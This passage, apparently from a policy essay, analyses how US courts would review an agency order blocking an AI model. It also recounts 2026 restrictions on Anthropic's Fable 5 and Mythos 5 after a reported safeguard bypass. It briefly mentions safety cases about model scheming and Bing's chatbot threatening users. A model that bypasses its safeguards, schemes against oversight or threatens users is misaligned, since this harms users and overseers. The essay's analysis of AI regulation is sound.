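American law has a way to avoid the preponderance problem. In the 1970s, employers could expose workers to air with up to 10 parts per million of benzene. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia at much higher exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 1 part per million, under a policy that presumed no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to find a "significant risk" before it could regulate.

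In a passage that only two other justices joined, Stevens put the burden on the agency to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left the agency to draw the line between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. Sadowitz cites an earlier survey that found American regulators acted fairly consistently on risks of one in a thousand, and less predictably on smaller ones.

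OSHA might have won if it had calculated the risk. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to about one in 2,000, which is much closer to the risk Stevens called significant than to the one he called trivial. But OSHA had refused to rely on the estimate and made no finding of its own about the size of the risk. It later assessed the risk and adopted the same limit in 1987.

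The opinion is useful for AI because it involves two probabilities. The agency must be more than 50 per cent sure that a significant risk exists, but the risk can be one in a thousand. Suppose a statute bans any model that "can take over a defended network". In the worked example, the agency is only 14 per cent sure that the model can do this after a positive finding, so it loses. If the statute bans any model that poses "a significant risk" of taking over a defended network, the agency needs to show only that the chance is probably high enough to count as significant, and 14 per cent may well be. The developer would then dispute the inputs, such as the 2 per cent and the false-alarm rate. Stevens gave agencies some help with this by allowing cautious assumptions that "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports.

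A legislature can also set a low probability threshold by statute. The Toxic Substances Control Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order tests on a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk, but the agency could restrict the chemical only if it "presents or will present" one. The D.C. Circuit held in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988) that a test order needs only a "more-than-theoretical basis". According to ELR's summary of the case, *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, the agency could infer that people were exposed to a chemical despite direct evidence that they weren't, if the evidence as a whole supported the inference.

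According to an archived EPA page, "unreasonable risk" meant weighing the probability and severity of harm against the benefits society would lose, which is roughly the threshold formula in words. Since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the EPA has decided whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. It considers them later, when it chooses a restriction.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others in the Benzene case, thought the plurality had put the burden of medical uncertainty "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". Requiring the agency to show that low exposures posed a significant risk might leave workers exposed until scientists could measure that risk. The same requirement for AI would put the public in that position if evaluators could show that a model might be dangerous but could not estimate how likely that was.

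### Precaution and the risks of delay

Marshall's concern is close to the precautionary principle. The best-known form of that principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a "lack of full scientific certainty" about serious or irreversible damage to the environment is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people would object, since full certainty is rarely available. A stronger version holds that nobody should go ahead with a risky activity until they have shown it to be safe. OSHA's policy on carcinogens came fairly close to that.

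The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also find the flaws the hospital needs to repair. Withholding it leaves those flaws in place for whoever next gets a comparable model. A rule against taking risks would therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle workable only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

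The threshold formula partly meets this objection because C_d counts the harm done by delay. But the threshold also depends on the value someone assigns to C_h. If a dangerous release would be a million times as harmful as a delay, the threshold is about one in a million. No existing test could bring the probability of danger below that, so a regulator who accepts a large enough C_h will stop every release. Sunstein himself defends a narrower rule for catastrophes, which lets regulators take special care against the worst outcomes but requires them to consider the cost of the precautions.

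A delay can also be short. Suppose that banning the model permanently would do a quarter as much harm as releasing a dangerous one, and holding it back for six weeks would do a twentieth as much. If one positive finding puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 14 per cent, the agency has good reason to hold it but not to ban it. The agency can use the six weeks to get a second test from a team with different methods. If that is also positive and the tests share few flaws, the case for a ban becomes strong. A mistaken hold does some damage, but the developer can still release the model afterwards, whereas nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

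### Safety cases and the burden of proof

In American administrative law, the burden of proof falls by default on the agency that proposes to act. Congress can move it, and has for new drugs and some toxic substances. The usual proposal for moving it in AI is to require a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain and notes its spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

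Safety cases for frontier AI typically rest on one of three arguments, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). An inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A control argument is that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do it. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

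A developer may not have made the kind of safety case it says it has, so this needs checking. Google DeepMind published what it called an inability case, claiming that scheming by its model could not cause severe harm when the company used the model internally. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the case assumed a certain level of oversight, so it was arguably a control case. A customer that builds the model into its own product may lack that oversight, and would be wrong to rely on the conclusion.

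The main reason for putting the burden on developers is that they hold most of the evidence. Courts are unlikely to change the rules for that reason, so a legislature would have to do it. In *E.M.D. Sales*, workers argued that their employer should face a stricter standard partly because it controlled the evidence, and the justices refused to impose one.

Moving the burden also achieves little unless the legislature says what the developer has to prove. After a positive finding in the worked example, the model is still 86 per cent likely to be safe. A developer who had to show only that its model was more likely safe than not could cite that figure and release the model. The developer should have to show that the risk is below a stated level, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly fixed an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation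 has long worked to a figure of one in a billion.

Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline. If the baseline is whatever rivals have already released, each new model can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

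A strict standard could be impossible to meet. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who is initially undecided whether a model causes harm at a given rate or at half that rate. To convince this regulator that the lower rate is correct, a developer would need 915 independent prompts without a failure if the higher rate is one in 100, and about 92,000 if it is one in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. For common harms, a test without failures is quite strong evidence. At a rate of one in 100, 520 prompts without a failure are stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Kaur concludes that for rare catastrophes, developers will need evidence other than benchmarks.

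The agency would have just as much trouble proving that a rare danger exists, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will usually lose. A legislature that leaves the burden where it normally falls is therefore deciding, whether or not it means to, which side will usually win disputes about rare catastrophes.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Much of the public debate over AI regulation concerns how much evidence officials should have before they act. Acting early and waiting both carry risks, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the evidence dilemma. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in the 2024 paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal" measures. Governor Gavin Newsom of California also appealed to "empirical evidence and science" that year when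 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large models. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risks.

Stevens made a good argument for this position in the Benzene case. Researchers had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected carcinogens. If suspicion were enough, OSHA could have imposed enormous costs on almost any industry for little benefit. Similarly, people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any powerful technology, so a regulator who acts on imagined harms needs some other way to decide where to stop.

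Casper and colleagues reply that demanding proof favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A record without accidents can mislead too. The shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related worry, that companies can gain control over regulators' decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply.

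Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. They quote S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s, tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas in early 2025 much of the evidence about AI's worst risks did not exist yet. Casper and colleagues make a stronger point when they complain that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose, although this doesn't show that the article was wrong.

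Their best argument distinguishes rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they also see it as a reason to adopt what they call process regulation, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. The threshold formula supports this argument, because if a reporting rule costs a thousandth of the harm it might help prevent, a probability of about 0.1 per cent is enough to justify it. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly process regulation, a year after his veto.

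The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* reports that by November 2026 models had exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, so some risks that used to be hypothetical were now documented. People who wanted to wait for evidence can argue that it arrived before any catastrophe did. Their opponents can reply that this was partly luck, and that the evidence would have come sooner if more governments had required companies to report it.

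Mandatory testing before release is the hardest measure to classify. Casper and colleagues count independent risk assessment as process regulation, which is right if the developer can sell the model during the assessment. If the release has to wait for the result, the requirement is also a temporary ban. A small probability of serious harm would justify a ban of a few weeks. If a slow or understaffed evaluator takes a year, C_d rises, and the agency should need stronger evidence of danger to keep the model off the market.

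## How do US courts review an agency's technical judgement?

American judges decide questions of law for themselves but defer to agencies on facts and predictions, so a lawsuit's result can depend on which kind of question the judges think they are answering. Suppose Congress lets an agency block any AI model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of serious harm to critical infrastructure. The agency's evaluators report that a new model took over six of ten simulated company networks, and the agency orders the developer not to release it. If the developer sues, it can argue that the agency misread the statute, that the test doesn't support the order, or that the agency overlooked something important.

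### What "unreasonable risk" means

The developer first argues that "unreasonable risk" means marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what attackers can already do. Rivals sell models that are nearly as good at hacking, so on this reading the developer's model poses little risk. The agency thinks the phrase covers a model's total risk. The rest of the statute doesn't settle which reading is correct.

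Before 2024, the agency would probably have won this argument under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The EPA had let states treat a whole industrial plant as one "stationary source" of pollution, and the Supreme Court upheld this using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even if the judges would have preferred another. The Court gave several reasons, including that regulation is complex, that filling gaps in a statute involves policy choices, and that agencies are indirectly accountable to the public through the president.

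In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. The case concerned a rule that made herring boats pay up to $710 a day for independent observers on board, under a statute that left unclear whether owners had to pay. A law that required outside evaluation of AI models without specifying who pays would invite a similar lawsuit. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He rejected the idea that Congress gives an agency power whenever it writes an unclear statute, and held that a statute has one best reading and no other is permissible.

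The agency can still try to persuade the judges that its reading is the best one. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which *Loper Bright* left in place, judges give an agency's interpretation more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with the agency's earlier positions. They treat the agency as an adviser, which is how Lackey thinks people should treat experts, whereas *Chevron* required them to set their own reading aside, much as Raz thought people should set aside their own judgement when following an authority's directive. The Supreme Court added in *Loper Bright* that an agency's reading may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. For example, if the evaluators can explain why nobody can measure a model's marginal risk separately from its total risk, the judges may doubt that Congress meant marginal risk.

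The agency's better argument is that Congress gave it discretion. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can do this by authorising an agency to define a term, by telling it to fill in the details of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". "Unreasonable risk" looks like such a phrase. The judges would then decide how far the discretion extends and check that the agency used it sensibly. They might hold, for instance, that the agency must weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, but leave the weighing to the agency.

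That outcome isn't guaranteed. In the Benzene case, four justices found a requirement of "significant risk" in a statute that used the word "safe", and judges could find a similar requirement here. Congress could make that less likely by writing "unreasonable risk, as the agency defines it by regulation" into the statute.

### Using an old statute

Congress has not passed a law like the hypothetical one, so an agency might try to block a model under a statute written for something else. It would then face the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs especially clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources without "clear congressional authorization". In *Deference Realities*,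 Stiglitz (2026) describes the doctrine as weighting decisions against agencies.

Good evaluations don't help with this problem. If an agency used a general product-safety law to block a leading AI model, the developer could concede that the model was dangerous and still win, because the dispute would be about whether Congress gave the agency that power. The hypothetical statute is much safer from this challenge because it mentions AI models. The developer might still raise the doctrine if the agency used the statute to take a much bigger step, such as banning all models whose weights the public can download.

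### Whether the evidence supports the order

If the agency wins on the legal questions, the court reviews its evidence and reasoning. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court checks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation. After a formal hearing, it looks for substantial evidence instead, but this makes little difference in practice. The standard account comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court gave four grounds for overturning an agency's decision.

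| Ground | How the agency could lose on it |
|---|---|
| It relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider | It blocked the model to help a rival company |
| It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | It never considered a short delay or a limited release |
| Its explanation runs counter to the evidence | It wrote that the model beats network defenders, but the simulated networks had none |
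| Its conclusion is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view | It inferred from success at a beginner's puzzle that the model could shut down the power grid |

In *State Farm*, the government had dropped a requirement that new cars protect people automatically, with either airbags or automatic seat belts. It did so because most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that people could detach. The justices unanimously held that it should have considered requiring airbags. The AI agency could make the same mistake by going straight to a ban. If its own evaluators had reported that stronger safeguards stopped most of the attacks, it would have to explain why it didn't order those safeguards instead.

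None of this requires the agency to prove that a disaster would happen. Congress had let the EPA restrict petrol additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency used this power to order a gradual reduction in lead. In January 1975 a panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rules. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the panel wanted facts showing that exhaust fumes added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount posed a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

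In 1976 the full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The majority held that the agency could assess a risk and act before anyone came to harm. Agencies are "unequipped with crystal balls", the court observed, and sometimes have to act on conflicting evidence or almost none. In a passage that the Environmental Law Reporter quotes, the court declined to demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when an expert official makes rules to protect public health under a precautionary statute and the evidence is uncertain and at the edge of scientific knowledge. The AI agency would rely heavily on this passage, since nobody can trace a future hospital shutdown to a model that isn't on sale yet.

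However, the *Ethyl* majority also gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", which judges can't do after *Loper Bright*. They would now have to conclude for themselves that a statute is precautionary before they could be lenient about the evidence. The AI agency should find it easier than the EPA did to show that its statute is precautionary, because "unreasonable risk" more obviously covers harms that may not happen than "will endanger" does.

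### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Courts defer most to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear waste would not leak once it was in permanent storage, although no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court upheld the instruction, holding that a court should generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". It helped that the Commission had admitted the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in its calculations.

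The Commission predicted that a danger would not appear, which is more like a null finding than a positive one. The doctrine therefore protects an agency that clears a model as much as one that blocks it. If the AI agency approved a release because its evaluators had found nothing, and a consumer group sued, the agency would invoke *Baltimore Gas* too. Null findings are usually weaker evidence, so judges who deferred equally to both kinds of finding would be too lenient towards approvals.

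*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened this line of cases. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, partly because the study had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, treated the choice of which effects and alternatives to study as a "predictive and scientific" judgement. He wrote that courts should not "micromanage" such choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The other three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

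In the same opinion, the Court says that courts generally review an agency's interpretation of a statute de novo, or afresh, which Walters, in *Janus-Faced Interpretation*, considers a remarkably clear statement of the rule against deference on law. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasts the Court's recent hostility to agencies with its sudden discovery that deference is a "bedrock principle". The two positions are consistent if judges can reliably tell law from scientific judgement. Bendisz (2026), in *Administrative Law's Neoclassical Turn in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, relates the decision to a theory meant to reconcile legislative supremacy and the rule of law with a government run largely by agencies.

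Critics doubt that the Court sorted the questions in a principled way. The environmental statute required a "detailed" study, and Kavanaugh agreed that the meaning of "detailed" was a question of law, but he then treated whether this study was detailed enough as mainly a matter for the agency. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), objects that he made this move in only a few sentences, and that the justices could as easily have defined the word themselves. It argues that without a method for separating the two kinds of question, the Court can decide statute by statute how much to defer. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified the standards for reviewing agencies' environmental duties, modified them or announced new ones.

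The AI agency should be careful about relying on *Seven County*. The environmental statute only requires agencies to study a project's effects, and they may approve a harmful project after doing so. An order that keeps a product off the market affects a company much more. The formal test would be the same, but judges might apply it with less deference to the agency.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

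*Loper Bright* changes fairly little about how courts review technical findings, though people often describe it as the end of deference to agencies. Roberts relied on the fact that the Administrative Procedure Act sets a deferential standard for factual and policy questions but not for legal ones. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) gives an example from water pollution law. Courts may decide what "best available technology economically achievable" means, but the EPA still decides which technology in each industry fits the description. In the AI case, judges would decide whether a mid-sized company's network counts as critical infrastructure, and the agency would decide whether the model can take over such a network.

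The developer now has more to gain from presenting a factual dispute as a legal one. Suppose the evaluators found that the model took over the networks only with help from a skilled operator. If the developer argued that this shows little about the danger to the public, it would be disputing the evidence, and judges would probably defer to the agency. If it argued instead that a model does not "pose" a risk when a human expert does the difficult part, it would be disputing the meaning of the statute, which judges would decide without deferring to the agency.

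Lawyers made this sort of choice long before *Loper Bright*. A report by Congress's auditor (GAO 1979) found that most lawsuits about EPA decisions depended on procedure or the reading of a statute rather than on science. But the choice used to matter less. The Harvard comment cites a 2008 study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, which found that courts upheld decisions of the EPA and the federal labour board about 64 per cent of the time, whether the dispute was about a statute's meaning or the agency's alleged arbitrariness.

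*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for an agency to change its reading of a statute as AI develops. Under *Chevron*, a court could accept a new interpretation even if it contradicted the agency's old one. Now courts apply the statute's best reading, which was fixed when Congress passed it. The agency can still apply that meaning to new facts, so it could find a model harmless in 2026 but dangerous in 2028 if users had better tools by then. But if Congress puts a technical limit in the statute, such as a number of computing operations, the agency can't change the limit by reinterpreting the statute and would need explicit power to set a new one.

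### How often agencies win

In December 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* predicted that the decision would affect the lower courts much more than the Supreme Court. Researchers have since measured how agencies fare in the lower courts. Their figures mainly concern arguments about statutes, so they are only indirect evidence of how judges treat technical findings.

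Craig examined the first six months after *Loper Bright*, including 111 appeals court decisions that cited it and 121 district court decisions that engaged with it seriously. Courts suspended, cancelled or sent back new rules in 31 of 37 decisions (84 per cent). They fully upheld agency orders, which include permits and enforcement actions, in 54 of 76 decisions (71 per cent). An agency that blocked one model would be issuing an order, while one that set a testing threshold for all models would be making a rule. On these figures, acting on one model at a time looks safer for the agency.

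The advantage is probably smaller than it appears from the figures. Craig points out that agencies generally use orders to run a statute day to day and are more likely to use rules to take it in a new direction. The first order to block an AI model would take a statute in a new direction too. Several of the 31 decisions also concerned the same Education Department rule on sex discrimination, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable without *Loper Bright*.

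*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 decisions from the first 14 months. It was written for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation. Goodwin and Holm counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court overturned the rule for another reason.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
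|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* still applied | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All | 91 | 52 (57%) |

An earlier study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, which Goodwin and Holm use for comparison, found that agencies won 77 per cent of cases under *Chevron* and 56 per cent under *Skidmore*. *Skidmore* seems to help agencies little now. Courts considered its factors in 15 of the 49 cases in which they chose the best reading, and agencies won eight of those 15. The 89 per cent win rate in cases about grants of discretion matters most for the AI agency, because "unreasonable risk" looks like such a grant. But judges decide whether a phrase grants discretion, and some may conclude that it does because they already think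 the agency is right, so a lawyer who persuaded a court that the phrase grants discretion would not necessarily have an 89 per cent chance of winning.

Stiglitz doubts that the official rules of deference make much difference. He used about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts since 1875. Legal experts labelled a sample, which he used to train language models to identify disputes over agencies' readings of statutes and record who won. Between 1920 and 2020, agencies won an average of 58 per cent of these cases in the appeals courts and 50 per cent in the Supreme Court. He compared results before and after the two main shifts towards deference, in 1937 and 1984, adjusting for changes in the judges and agencies involved.

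Neither shift had a consistent effect. All but one of his estimates for *Chevron*'s arrival in the appeals courts were precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points, the average difference between two randomly chosen circuits. This is hard to reconcile with the gap of about 20 points that Barnett and Walker found between *Chevron* and *Skidmore*. One possible explanation is that judges invoked *Chevron* more readily when they already agreed with the agency.

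Stiglitz's method could miss a real effect. Agencies that expect deference may adopt bolder readings of their statutes, which would keep their success rate level. Stiglitz argues that bolder readings would not offset the whole benefit of deference, but he accepts that they make an effect harder to detect.

His own explanation is that judges are generalists with one to four law clerks, most of them recent graduates, and can't rework every technical dispute from the beginning. Agreeing with the agency is usually less work. But when judges care enough about a case, they can find a way to rule against the agency under almost any doctrine. He therefore expects courts to keep deferring in most cases and to overrule agencies in a few important and controversial ones. An order that stops a leading company from releasing its best model would almost certainly be one of those, so the agency shouldn't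 rely much on average success rates.

### How much deference technical findings deserve

The best argument for strong deference is that judges would make more mistakes than evaluators do. If the developer's expert says that the evaluators' instructions to the model gave away the solution, a judge can't run the test again with different instructions. She can only compare the two sides' explanations, and she may not fully understand either. Another argument is that officials who answer to an elected president have a better claim than judges with life tenure to decide how much risk the public should bear.

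The argument from competence supports deferring to evaluators on what the model did, and the argument from accountability supports deferring to the agency on what risk to accept. Neither argument applies when an agency presents a policy choice as a scientific result.

In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that agencies often hide policy choices behind technical language. This protects them from political criticism and makes judges more likely to defer. For example, science often can't settle how dangerous a small dose of a chemical is, so an agency has to choose an assumption, and the choice depends partly on how cautious it wants to be. In the AI case, someone has to make a similar choice to decide that a model "can" take over company networks because it took over six out of ten. If the agency writes only "testing established that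 the model can take over company networks" in its order, neither the public nor the court can tell that someone made a choice.

Emily Hammond Meazell's *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation of Agency Science* (2011) criticised "super deference", the extra leniency that courts give to scientific predictions under *Baltimore Gas*. Meazell argued that it encourages the practice Wagner described, because an agency gets more lenient review by making its decision look more scientific. She wanted judges to work through an agency's science and explain it in ordinary language, which would expose gaps and hidden choices without requiring judges to do the science themselves.

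Two judges in *Ethyl* disagreed about whether courts can assess an agency's technical reasoning. David Bazelon thought it dangerous for judges without technical training to assess scientific evidence, and wanted them to focus on whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough to tell whether the agency's reasoning was coherent.

Leventhal and Meazell have the better approach for AI findings. A judge who asked the agency to explain the test in plain words would probably find out that the simulated networks were undefended, which a fair procedure would not reveal. She can ask why the agency set the threshold at six out of ten rather than nine, and send the order back if it has no answer, without deciding which threshold is right. An agency with good reasons could easily explain them. Bazelon's worry is still a good reason for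 her to stop there, because a judge who starts choosing between rival methods of prompting a model is likely to choose wrongly.

### The record an evaluator has to leave

A court normally reviews the evidence the agency had when it made its decision, and upholds the decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The Supreme Court established the rule about reasons in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). An evaluator therefore can't make up for missing evidence or reasons by testifying later. If the evaluators knew in March that the model had also beaten defended networks but left this out of their report, the agency can't count on using it when the case reaches court in September.

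The report should give the result of every attempt, including the failures, and state which version of the model the evaluators tested, with what tools and safeguards, for how long, and with how much human help. It should explain why success on these simulated networks is evidence about real ones. If the networks had no defenders, the report should say so and explain what the result still shows. If it leaves this out, the developer will argue that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem.

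*Baltimore Gas* suggests that evaluators are safer admitting their doubts than leaving them out. The Commission won partly because it had been open about what it didn't know. The evaluators' report should therefore show how wide the margin of error is on a result from only ten attempts. It should also include contrary evidence, such as the developer's own tests, and explain why the evaluators gave it less weight.

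The evaluators should not state their findings in the words of the statute. Judges have good reason to respect a finding such as "The model took over six of ten undefended networks without human help." "The model poses an unreasonable risk" adds conclusions about law and acceptable danger, which the agency should reach and explain itself. The agency should also explain why a delay or a limited release would not be enough, and why it treated this model differently from any similar one it had allowed. If some of the evidence is classified, the agency may be able to show that part to the judges privately, but the developer can't correct mistakes in evidence it hasn't seen, so the agency should rely as much as possible on material it can disclose.

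A thin record could lead to harm that the agency can't undo. In Craig's study, courts suspended or set aside the rule in 29 of the 31 decisions against new rules. In the other two, they only sent the rule back for the agency to fix. If a court suspended or set aside an order blocking an AI model, the developer could publish the model's weights while the evaluators were still rewriting their report.

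## What happened when the US government acted on claims of AI risk in 2026?

The US government restricted Anthropic twice in 2026 on national security grounds, without publishing a test result to justify either restriction. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. In June the Commerce Department cut off two of Anthropic's models after another company reported a way to bypass their safeguards. Only the June order arose from a finding about a model, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's designation and reached opposite results.

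### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards so that the public can use it. Mythos, which is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, has some of those safeguards removed and is available only to selected users. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to both, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

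The government said a trusted partner had found a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the partner was Amazon, which had conflicting interests because it invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models. Anthropic replied that the methods were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It also called the weaknesses minor, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

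Amazon and Anthropic could both have been right. An evaluator could have checked Anthropic's reply by trying the same methods on rival models. If they worked equally well there, the finding would give little reason to think Fable's safeguards were unusually weak. But a bypass is only as dangerous as the abilities it unlocks, so a flaw shared by every company's model could still be more dangerous in Fable if Fable was much better at hacking. To settle the point, someone would have to compare what each model could do once its safeguards failed. The government published no such comparison.

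CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, was well placed to assess the model's risks. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but the tests apparently had little influence on the government's decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes it to a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less say. Officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders can't tell whether its results supported the order.

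The order was also a poor match for the reported danger. An American criminal could use a method for getting around Fable's safeguards as easily as a foreign one, but the order applied only to foreigners. Officials were using an export law, which gave them no obvious way to restrict Americans. Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for everyone addressed the danger more completely than the order did, but it was much worse for customers.

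### Eighteen days, and a request to OpenAI

On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations, after the company worked with officials on risks that neither side disclosed. Releasing the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if officials mainly wanted to control who used the model. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both versions. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Any formal conditions do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed the weakness, officials decided it was minor, or Bessent and Wiles, who had pressed for access to reopen, simply won the argument.

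A short suspension needs less evidence than a ban. Stopping access for a couple of weeks of checks was therefore defensible if officials saw even a modest chance that the bypass would let criminals use Fable to attack hospitals or banks. Their failure to explain afterwards what the checks had found is harder to defend, because other developers with similar weaknesses learned nothing about what they should fix.

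The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said on 26 June that it would first offer the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on the framework under the June executive order, and said such access should not become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Altman's distinction is useful because evaluators can assess how dangerous a model is but have no special knowledge of which companies should get it first.

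OpenAI's delay would have been very hard to challenge in court. Judges normally review an agency's action only when it is final and has legal consequences, and a request that a company accepts has no legal consequences. OpenAI could in theory have refused, though it had just seen the government shut off a rival's best models.

### Is using a model an export?

The June order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. The Commerce Department often sends these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter cited two provisions. The first is a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and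 Venezuela, but the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why it also covered people from all other countries. The second lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

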